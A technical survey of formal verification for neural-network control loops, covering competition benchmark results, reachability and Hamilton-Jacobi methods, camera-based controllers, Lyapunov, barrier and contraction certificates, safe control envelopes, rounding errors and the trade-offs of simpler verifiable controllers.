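| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
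| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | proved, 4 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4 s |
| Unicycle steering to a goal | 4 | 10 s (50) | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | no verdict |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | no verdict | no result | no verdict |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | proved for a smaller start, 227 s | no verdict | no result |

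The cruise-control proof is typical of what these programs do well. Two cars drive at about 30 metres per second, the leading car brakes, and the network in the following car has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. The proof covers starting gaps from 79 to 100 metres, but little variation in speed.

The quadrotor results depend heavily on the choice of method. The drone's network has 192 neurons and must bring it to a set altitude from any start within 0.4 of the origin in each position and velocity coordinate. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove this only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in all six coordinates, which is a trillionth of the volume. An engineer who had tried only JuliaReach might well have suspected a fault in the controller.

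The programs found a starting state from which the airplane drifts too far sideways within seven control steps, which violates its specification. Ordinary simulation suggests such a run but doesn't quite prove it, because the simulator rounds its numbers. The programs therefore compute an enclosure that contains the exact run and check that the whole enclosure leaves the permitted region.

No program has solved the docking benchmark, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of this limit. The margin is also small at the start. The spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the closest starting position is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates the top speed there by 2 per cent fails. JuliaReach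 proved that the spacecraft obeys the limit when the starting velocities are halved.

For the cart-pole, a pendulum on a moving cart, the specification requires the angle and the cart's position to stay within 0.001 of their targets after eight seconds. The controller issues 50 commands a second, and the enclosure has to stay tight enough over 500 steps. CORA verified the specification only after the starting range of every variable was shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

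In another benchmark, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with one of several accelerations. The specification covers every choice, but the programs assumed a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Three choices at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible sequences, and neither assumption covers a pilot who varies the response.

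The benchmarks are the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025). A fifth program, NNV, took part that year. The verdicts of the four returning programs have hardly changed since, though JuliaReach has become several times faster on some benchmarks. The racing drone's controller has fewer neurons than some of these networks, but the drone's course takes much longer than five seconds to fly, and five seconds at its command rate would already be 2,500 steps.

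### One pendulum, three verdicts

The competition uses the pendulum from the earlier sections, with the same mass, length and weak gravity. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons that issues a new torque every 0.05 seconds. The rod starts at a lean between 1.0 and 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) with a small outward velocity. From half a second to one second after the start, its lean must stay between 0 and 1 radian. This requirement is modest, since the linear law from the second section would bring the rod from the worst starting state to about 0.73 radians in half a second.

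CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the network meets the requirement, but immrax proved that it does not. Both results can be correct because immrax updates the network's torque continuously, while the other programs hold each torque for 0.05 seconds. With continuous updates, a rod that starts at the largest lean and velocity is still beyond 1 radian after half a second.

Raising the sampling rate would bring the sampled loop closer to the continuous one, and could make a controller that meets its specification violate it. The sampling rate is part of the closed loop, so any change to it requires a new proof.

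A third version of the loop replaces the continuous plant with a step-by-step approximation, called Euler's rule:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\delta\,f(x_k,u_k),$$

where δ is the length of a step and f gives the rates of change. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use this version and find that the same network violates the requirement. Euler's rule moves the rod at the velocity it had at the start of the step. If the rod accelerates towards upright at 8 radians per second squared, as it does at first under the linear law, the approximation falls behind by 0.01 radians in each step. With a requirement that the network only just meets, that may be enough to change the verdict.

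### The loop as one large network

CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande and colleagues, applies network verification methods to the closed loop. It treats several steps of the loop as one calculation, in which copies of the controller alternate with copies of the plant. Polyhedral enclosures provide linear bounds on the plant's nonlinear functions, so the program can pass bounds through the plant as it would through a layer of neurons.

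By default, CLIPPER computes a box after each step, which is fast but discards the correlations between variables. When a box is too large to prove the claim, the program expresses the state at that step as a linear function of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves much of this lost information. It can also split the starting set or a neuron, or divide the possible states at an intermediate time and follow each part from there. With the same number of parts, dividing at an intermediate time gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

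In tests published in September 2026, CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances, more than any of the five programs it was compared with; CORA came next with eight. Four of the specifications are false in the version of the benchmarks that Akinwande and colleagues use, and these instances counted as solved if the program computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER certified six of the eight specifications they treat as true. The quadrotor and docking benchmarks remained unsolved.

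One of the six certificates is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The TORA benchmark is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight, and its first specification requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. The paper lists a time step of one second for this instance. With that step, Euler's rule puts the cart below −2 on the third step from every permitted start, before the controller's commands can affect its position. The listed settings and the certificate therefore can't both be right. A finer step in the actual experiment would explain the result.

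These results are not comparable with the competition's, even though the benchmarks have the same names. In the competition, the plant moves continuously between commands, and the programs have to enclose that motion. CLIPPER's version approximates the motion in discrete steps using Euler's rule, which can change the behaviour a great deal. A mass on a spring without friction swings with constant amplitude, but with the half-second steps of the other two TORA instances, Euler's rule triples the amplitude in ten steps. All four programs proved the specifications of both instances in the competition, but both specifications are false in the discrete version. CORA proved the quadrotor's specification in 33 seconds in the competition but failed on the discrete version. CROWN-Reach had no discrete mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its code. They also left out three of the competition's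 systems, including the cart-pole.

A proof about Euler's rule applies to a real machine only if it bounds the rule's error, which these proofs don't do.

The experiments also suggest that, at this size, the plant is harder to handle than the network. CLIPPER can split neurons or refine its model of the plant, and on these benchmarks it never split a neuron. Only seven of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons were undecided during the first pass. The wrapping effect also enlarges CLIPPER's boxes when the unicycle turns, which is probably why CORA was six times faster there. A stronger network verifier would make little difference to such a problem, though it might for a larger controller.

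### Working backwards on a grid

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from failure to find the states that can lead to it. Let l(x) measure how far state x is from failure, where zero or less means the system has failed. For an aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of a runway's centreline, l is 10 minus its distance from the line in metres. The method computes V(x, t), the smallest l that the worst disturbances and sensor errors can cause between time t and the end of the horizon, starting from state x. If V is 3, the aircraft stays at least 3 metres inside the limit for that period under any permitted disturbances and sensor errors. If V is zero or less, the state can lead to failure.

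The value satisfies the equation

$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{d,e}\nabla V\cdot h(x,d,e),\;\; l(x)-V\Bigr\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x),$$

where h is the closed loop's rate of change, d a disturbance and e an error in the estimated state. The computer begins at the final time T, where V equals l, and steps backwards. At every point of a grid it finds the disturbance and error that lower V fastest. The second term keeps V from exceeding l, since a state that is close to failure now can't have a better worst case later.

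The set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can take any shape the grid can resolve, so it doesn't suffer from wrapping. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares the method with NNV on a simulated rover that uses a neural network to steer around an obstacle. NNV's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi set for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for two and a half seconds.

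The grid also limits the method to a few state variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million points, and a quadrotor's twelve would need 10²⁴. In a second rover study, the uncertainty about the rover's position grows while its headlights are off, so time becomes a fourth grid dimension. α,β-CROWN took about half an hour to bound the network's commands at 100 million points, and solving the equation then took 20 seconds. The solution gives the longest time the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state.

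For a simpler rover controller, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the equation identified, because randomly drawn errors rarely form the dangerous sequences.

The Hamilton–Jacobi method solves its equation approximately on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer. A strict proof by this method would need a separate bound on the grid's error, whereas interval methods add an allowance for error at each step.

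### Cameras in the loop

Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway, so none of these methods can start from that set. Researchers have mostly studied the problem on one example, a network called TaxiNet that uses a wing-mounted camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centreline. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes the aircraft fail. Their search is a form of falsification, whereas a proof needs some mathematical substitute for the camera.

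One substitute is a bound on the error in the network's estimate of position and heading, which removes the images from the proof. Lin and colleagues take this approach for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. With the controller they tested, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the bounds cover 99.68 per cent of the observed errors. The guarantee fails at 99.7 per cent, though different controller gains restored it.

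If the camera supplied ten images a second and their errors were independent, the remaining 0.32 per cent would mean that about 47 per cent of 20-second runs contained at least one error outside the bounds. Real errors in successive images are related, so this figure is only a rough guide. An error outside the bounds would not necessarily send the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would not apply to that run. The proof also assumes that real runways produce no larger errors than the simulated images did.

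The other substitute is a second network that generates images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. (Sydney Katz led this study; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. It produces a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Connecting its output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which ordinary reachability methods can handle.

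Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centreline within a few seconds. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. They checked how well the generator covers these images by computing the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can make. The check is sensible, but it only compares the generator with its own training images, so a perfect score gives no assurance about snow if those images contain none.

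The proof method also lost correlations, as in the halving example. It divided the states into a grid of cells, bounded the steering command for each cell, and applied the bounds to the plant separately. After each step it rounded the result up to whole cells, which enlarged the set again. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce both errors. They attach the plant's equations to the network as a final layer, so the command stays linked to the state that caused it, and they join several steps into one larger network before rounding. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set was 175 per cent larger than theirs.

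Cai and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect an obstacle. Its images have 24 times as many values as the taxiing images, and the older method couldn't prove any starting state safe. Their method could prove some safe, but joining more than three steps took too much computation. With a convolutional controller that issues 20 commands a second, 3,868 of the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds remained undecided, meaning that simulation found no crash but the program couldn't prove them safe.

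Akinwande and colleagues later proved 1,116 of these cells safe. In 1,105 of them, drag alone would stop the car before the obstacle even if the controller never braked, so the proof holds for any controller and any image. The other 11 required CLIPPER's analysis of the network. Another 2,752 cells are still undecided. The image experiments took 120 hours on a large graphics processor.

The generator in the braking study also has four numbers that represent changes in the scene, and the analysis lets each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Katz and colleagues allowed a range from −1 to 1. The two generators may use different scales, but an assessor would want to see which changes in weather, light and traffic such a small range covers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

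## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

A reachability program follows the loop step by step, so its guarantee covers only the steps it computes. A *certificate* removes this limit. It is a function of the state that satisfies a fixed inequality at every step, which an engineer can verify by checking just one step from every state in a region.

In the loop from the previous section, a two-neuron controller halves the state x at every step. One step from any x between −1 and 1 therefore halves V(x) = |x|, so the new state is also in that range and the same argument applies to every later step. This one check proves that x stays between −1 and 1 and converges to zero, however long the loop runs.

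### Conditions on a single step

Let $g(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ be one step of the closed loop, with the network π inside it. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and in discrete time it must satisfy

$$V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least a tenth at each step, and after 44 steps less than 1 per cent of it is left. V was quadratic for the pendulum's linear controller, but it can also be a neural network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

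$$V(x)=|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)|+\lVert(\epsilon I+R^{\mathsf T}R)(x-x^*)\rVert_1 ,$$

where φ is a network, x* is the target, ε is a small positive number and training adjusts the matrix R. This V is positive away from the target whatever the weights are, so the verifier only has to prove the decrease.

The decrease usually holds only in part of the state space, and the proof needs a region that the loop can't leave. Network verifiers accept boxes, but a trajectory can leave a box even while V is falling. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a box and a level ρ, and certify the part of the box where V is below ρ. For every x in the box, the verifier must show that

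$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\bigl(V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\text{ is in the box}\bigr).$$

If a trajectory starts in the certified part, it stays in the box and V stays below ρ, so the same argument applies from the next state.

Earlier methods required the Lyapunov function V to decrease everywhere in a box around the target, then certified only the region inside the largest contour of V that fits in the box. Yang and colleagues show how much this can leave out, using a control loop that shrinks two variables by 10 per cent at each step, with V the sum of their squares. Every starting point in a square around the target converges, but the largest circle inside the square covers only 79 per cent of it. With six variables, the largest ball covers 8 per cent of the box, and with twelve it covers 0.03 per cent.

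A barrier function h proves safety without convergence. It is negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at every permitted start, and it must satisfy

$$h(g(x))\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x)\quad\text{whenever }h(x)\ge0,$$

with α between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it is not negative at the next step either. A pendulum that rocks forever within its permitted range can have a barrier function but no Lyapunov function. Like Bak and Tran's collision search, the discrete condition ignores what happens between samples. For a plant in continuous time, the corresponding condition limits how fast h may fall as it approaches zero. Li and colleagues also give a version that requires only that some permitted command satisfies the inequality. That version proves that a safe command exists, which is useful for a runtime guard, but not that the network chooses it.

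### Training a controller with its certificate

Nobody knows a suitable V for a network in advance, so researchers usually train the controller and V together. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced the standard procedure, which uses *counterexample-guided synthesis*. A training program fits both functions to a sample of states, and an SMT solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the sample and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, the procedure ends with a certificate. According to Yang and colleagues, the procedure produced only simple controllers at first, because SMT solvers work poorly when the plant, the controller and V are all complicated.

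Most of the search for violations can take little computation. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) first follow the gradient from many starting points, and in one example they also search with a swarm of 1,000 points. They call the SMT solver, dReal, only when these searches find nothing. dReal divides the region into boxes and bounds the conditions on each one. If a box is still undecided when it reaches a minimum size, the solver reports a violation there, which may be a false alarm. Its proofs remain sound, and Hu and colleagues retrain only on states that really violate the conditions.

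Training can also satisfy the conditions with a certified region that is nearly empty and therefore useless. This happens when V is above the level ρ almost everywhere. To discourage this, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training score that favours large regions.

A controller trained on individual counterexamples may satisfy the conditions everywhere and still take hours to verify, because the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Shi and colleagues' main change is to train the controller to improve these bounds. They divide the box into smaller boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation over each one and adjust the weights to lower it. During training, they also split boxes whose bounds stay high. α,β-CROWN then does the final proof, starting from the boxes that training produced.

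### Close to the target

Near the target, V and its decrease both approach zero, so any fixed error in the bounds eventually becomes too large. In the halving loop, for positive x and κ = 0.1, the solver must show that 0.5x − 0.9x ≤ 0. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so its upper bound on the interval from a to b is 0.5b − 0.9a, which proves the claim only if b is at most 1.8 times a. Twelve such intervals can cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number can cover the range all the way down to zero.

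Hu and colleagues treat a small ball around the target separately. Inside the ball the loop is almost linear, so they linearise it, find a quadratic Lyapunov function and use the loop's second derivatives to bound the linearisation error. The two proofs can be combined only if the local proof covers the whole ball. In their first example, the ball has a radius of 0.1, and the local proof allows a radius of up to 0.83. In their second, a magnet that holds up an iron ball, the radius is 0.04 and the limit is 0.062.

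Hu and colleagues estimate the maximum of the second derivatives from a dense sample of points, so the local step is not strictly a proof. In the magnet example, the condition would fail if the true maximum were more than about 54 per cent above the sampled one. That may be unlikely for such smooth functions, but a certificate should exclude it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds on derivatives analytically, and a similar approach could make the local step a proof. The local method also needs smooth neurons, because a ReLU that switches at the target has no second derivative there.

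Linear relaxation works better than plain intervals because it keeps both terms as multiples of x and combines them into −0.4x, which is never positive for x ≥ 0. Yang and colleagues therefore adapted α,β-CROWN to split boxes at the target.

In their tutorial, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for continuous-time systems by checking only the states between a small contour of V and a large one. The proof shows that every trajectory that starts in the large region enters the small one in finite time and stays there, but not that it converges to the target. This is enough for most machines if the small region is smaller than the error the engineer can accept.

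### Results for small plants

Yang and colleagues produced what they describe as the first formal neural certificate for a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle. A second network, called an observer, estimates the rest of the state. The motor can supply only a third of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, so it can't push a resting rod straight back up from more than 19.5 degrees from upright.

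Their largest plant is a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. α,β-CROWN took 1.1 hours to verify the controller that measures the full state, and 8.9 hours to verify the one that estimates the state with an observer. The proof with an observer is harder because it must cover every combination of true state and estimation error. With the training method of Shi and colleagues, the times fell to 49 seconds and 0.8 hours, and the certified regions became 16 and 164 times larger by volume. In six dimensions, a 16-fold increase in volume makes the region about 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

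Other recent work mainly enlarges the certified region. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports larger regions than earlier methods on all its continuous-time benchmarks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) expands the region after training, without changing the networks, and leaves higher-dimensional plants to future work.

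### Contraction

A loop is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one target, whereas contraction can also show that a drone converges to a moving path. For a loop $\dot x=f(x)$, the proof needs a positive definite matrix M(x), which defines how to measure distance near x, such that

$$M\,Df+Df^{\mathsf T}M+\dot M\preceq-2c\,M ,$$

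where Df is the matrix of derivatives of f, $\dot M$ is the rate at which M changes along the motion, and c > 0 is the rate of convergence. With a constant M and a linear loop, this is the Lyapunov inequality from the pendulum's proof.

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a controller for an inverted pendulum together with a network for the contraction metric M. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. To verify it, a program divides the state space into boxes, bounds every entry of the matrix inequality on each box, and builds one worst-case matrix from the bounds. If no eigenvalue of that matrix is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. The certified rectangle extends to leans of 160 degrees and angular velocities of 5.33 radians per second.

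Davydov sets c to zero in the check, so the result shows only that distances don't grow, not that they shrink. The inequality also doesn't cover states outside the rectangle, and the pendulum can leave it. A rod that leans 160 degrees and is still moving outward leaves at once, whatever the controller does. Li and colleagues' version of the method first requires a proof that trajectories stay in the region.

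*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) applies contraction to a quadrotor with ten state variables. Its program checks $2^n$ matrices for n state variables, 1,024 here, and a graphics processor can check them in parallel. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation, and ended with a verified region in all ten dimensions.

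| Plant | State variables | What the check covers | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Davydov | 2 | non-growing distances up to 160 degrees | 20,000 training rounds |
| Magnet and iron ball, Hu and colleagues | 3 | starts within 1.5 mm of a 7 mm gap, at most | dReal, plus a sampled local step |
| Planar quadrotor, Yang and colleagues | 6 | convergence to the target | 1.1 hours to verify |
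| Planar quadrotor, Shi and colleagues | 6 | the same, for 16 times the volume | 49 seconds to verify |
| Quadrotor, Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | contraction in a ten-dimensional region | under 10 minutes to train |

### Checking a network against a safe envelope

For some plants, engineers already know which commands are safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use this knowledge instead of training a certificate. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state, usually more than one. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, shows that any controller that obeys the rule is safe for unlimited time. They then have to show that the network obeys it.

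Their running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. A simplified envelope shows how the method works. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the time between commands. The car can still avoid a collision if

$$v^2<2Bp .$$

An acceleration a is permitted if this inequality will still hold when the next command is due:

$$vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}<p .$$

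This form assumes that the gap is still closing at that time. With B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 seconds, a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 42.5 metres, the left-hand side is 42.0 for a = 0 and 42.8 for a = 2 m/s², so the car may hold its speed for another tenth of a second but may not accelerate at 2 m/s². Full braking is permitted as long as the first inequality holds.

The network now has to satisfy a condition that relates its inputs to its outputs and does not involve time. For every gap and speed that satisfy the first inequality, the acceleration it chooses must satisfy the second. The method, VerSAILLE, derives such conditions automatically from the logical proof. If a sound verifier confirms that the network satisfies them, the guarantee for the envelope also applies to the network.

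Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the conditions to be proved here contain squares and products. A second program, Mosaic, replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, splits the problem into simple cases and passes them to an ordinary verifier. When that verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks the original conditions there exactly. This lets it discard false alarms without losing completeness.

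Besides cruise control, the VerSAILLE study covers a vertical collision-avoidance system, whose networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. It proves safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, it lists all the regions where the networks violate the conditions. Engineers can use this list to retrain the networks or design a fallback controller. A violation doesn't always lead to a collision, because an envelope may also forbid safe commands.

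### Models, disturbances and sensors

All these proofs hold for a model of the plant. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes. A benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues replaces the planar quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This suits verifiers that handle only ReLUs, but the proof carries over to the original equations only with a bound on the network's error, as with Euler's rule.

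Hu and colleagues calculate the plant's coefficients from measurements instead of assuming they are known. When the measurements are noisy, they require V to decrease for every set of coefficients consistent with the data and a stated bound on the noise. They do assume that they know which terms may appear in the plant's equations, so the proof doesn't cover a plant with any other term.

Disturbances need a bound too. Suppose a gust can add at most d to V in one step, so that

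$$V(x_{k+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_k)+d .$$

The state stays in the region V ≤ ρ if d is at most κρ. With ρ = 1, the loop tolerates an addition to V of up to 0.1 at every step if κ = 0.1, but only 0.01 if κ = 0.01, so a controller that converges more slowly tolerates smaller disturbances. The loop must stay in the region but no longer has to settle at the target.

Most of the proofs also assume that the controller measures the whole state exactly. Yang and colleagues relax this assumption with their observer, but they allow uncertainty only in the initial conditions. They assume that the sensors have no noise and that the observer's model of the plant is exact. Doyle's counterexample showed how little model error a linear controller with an estimator may tolerate, and nothing in the neural version rules out the same weakness.

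### Rounding

The proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Let v = θ + 0.5ω, as in the pendulum's linear law, and consider the controller

$$u=10^8-\mathrm{ReLU}(v+10^8).$$

In exact arithmetic this equals −v for every state the pendulum could reach, so the proof for the linear law applies. In the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic common for neural networks, representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. For any v between −4 and 4, the sum rounds to 10⁸ and the command is zero, so the rod falls.

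Rounding in the verifier can also hide a fault. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues constructed networks that a supposedly exact verifier reported as robust although they were not. These networks use extreme weights, which trained networks rarely contain but a supplier could insert deliberately. Rechecking by hand in fractions, as for the pendulum's matrix P, is impractical for a network with thousands of weights. Instead, the verifier has to round every bound in the safe direction, or a second program has to check its proof exactly.

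Small controllers often use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of binary places. If the pendulum's controller keeps eight places and drops the rest, any torque request below 1/256 newton metres becomes zero. A resting rod that leans less than 0.22 degrees then gets no torque, so it tips further until the request reaches 1/256 newton metres. The rod can stay near upright, but the proof that it converges to upright no longer holds.

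Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the envelope method to account for such errors. They found that one of the cruise-control envelopes from the earlier work isn't robust to errors in the command. The simplified envelope above has the same weakness. At a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap barely over 40 metres, it allows only full braking. If the brakes deliver 4.99 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 40.08 metres and hits the other car at about 0.9 m/s.

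Acting earlier doesn't always protect a system from small errors. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert give the example of a robot that approaches a wall and can only stop or move forward. A tiny forward error at each step eventually carries it into the wall, wherever it tries to stop. If it can also reverse, it can correct the error. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller picks a command and an opponent picks the worst error within a stated bound. An envelope is robust if the controller can always keep the system safe, whatever the opponent does.

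They then verify that the network's commands remain safe under every error within the bound. Finally, a program called Daisy chooses how many binary places each calculation needs to keep the total rounding error within that bound. They modified the cruise-control envelope, while the vertical collision-avoidance envelope tolerated limited errors without changes. They obtained fixed-point controllers for both systems, with guarantees for unlimited time.

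### Proofs about more capable systems

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems far more capable than a cruise controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. In the cruise-control example, the world model is the equations for the gap and the specification is that the gap stays positive. ARIA, a British government research agency, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for extending the approach to more capable AI systems.

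Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof establishes facts about a model, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to model accurately. The objection is strong for systems that act through biology or people. For example, proving that a newly designed DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a living organism, and better verifiers would not supply that knowledge.

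A partial reply is that the model needn't be accurate in every detail if it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the world model and accept guarantees that bound a probability. The cruise-control envelope, for example, ignores the engine and tyres and needs only a lower limit on braking, and the proof covers any network that passes the check, whatever its size. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which dangers have such a cautious model. A collision between two cars has one, but it's hard to see what that model would be for a system that writes software or advises a government.

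Proofs that took less work would help wherever such a model exists. Language models can already contribute new proofs, as with Ahmadi and colleagues' hardness theorem, but people had to check that proof. If a language model writes a proof in a formal language, a small program can check it, so nobody has to trust the language model. Differential dynamic logic already has a proof checker, KeYmaera X, so envelopes are a good place to try this. The engineer would still have to measure the lower limit on braking, including on wet roads and with worn tyres.

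## Choosing a controller that can be verified

Before building the controller, an engineer can make it easier to verify by limiting the size of the network, limiting the torque it may command, or not using a network at all. Each restriction makes some proof easier but rules out some behaviour that a network might have learned. The options below are ordered from most to least restrictive.

### Keeping the linear law

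The strictest option is to use no neural network. Hu and colleagues regard a restriction to linear or fixed-form control laws as a fundamental limit on performance. How much performance is lost depends on the task, and for a while the loss looked surprisingly small.

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear controllers for six simulated robots, ranging from a swimmer to a humanoid, on standard benchmarks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Most researchers used multi-layer networks for these tasks. The linear controllers scored within 14 per cent of published network results on five tasks and nearly three times as high on the swimmer.

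*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses an even simpler training method. The method picks a small random change to all the gains, runs the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and moves the gains towards whichever version scored better. It found linear controllers for the humanoid that scored over 11,500, the highest result reported at the time.

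The scores make these controllers look better than they are, though. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step in which it doesn't fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. Some of the trained humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

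Linear controllers did less well than neural networks on harder tasks. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that controllers trained in the usual way fell over after small pushes, so they varied the robots' masses and strengths and started some training runs with the robot lying on the ground. The linear controller for a two-legged walker learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than a neural network. On the HalfCheetah running task, Mania and colleagues' linear controller scored 5,024, while a newer method for training networks had already reached about 11,500. Linear controllers probably matched networks in early tests more because of the tasks than because of linear control itself.

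A walking robot isn't easy to verify even with a linear controller. The remaining difficulty is in the plant, whose equations change abruptly each time a foot touches the ground, so the short proof for the pendulum doesn't apply.

### A network with limited authority

A less strict option is to keep the linear law as the main controller and add a neural network whose output has a fixed cap. Robotics researchers already train networks to correct an existing controller, which they call residual reinforcement learning. But *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such designs usually don't enforce stability. With a cap, we can treat the network's output as a bounded disturbance in the proof.

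Take the pendulum whose motor supplies at most 0.2 newton metres. The linear law requests −v, where v = θ + 0.5ω, and the network adds a torque n that never exceeds ε in size. The function V₂ from the second section can be written as

$$V_2=\tfrac18\theta^2+\tfrac14v^2 .$$

For the linearised pendulum, as long as the total request is within the motor's limit,

$$\dot V_2=-\tfrac12\theta^2-v^2+2vn\;\le\;-4\sqrt{V_2}\,\bigl(\sqrt{V_2}-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

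The first two terms come from the linear law and add up to −4V₂. The third comes from the network and is largest when the network uses its full control authority in the wrong direction. Even then, V₂ falls whenever it is above ε². When the request exceeds the motor's limit, V₂ still falls as long as |v| < 0.4, as it did without the network.

The proof therefore covers the same resting starts as before, up to 18.7 degrees, for any cap below 0.2, but a larger cap loosens the bound on where the rod ends up. With a cap of 0.05, a quarter of the motor's torque, the rod ends up within 8.1 degrees of upright, and the sine term hardly changes this figure. That is about twice the 3.8 degrees at which a network would hold the rod if it always pushed one way with its full 0.05. With a cap of 0.1 the bound is 16 degrees, and at 0.2 there is no guarantee.

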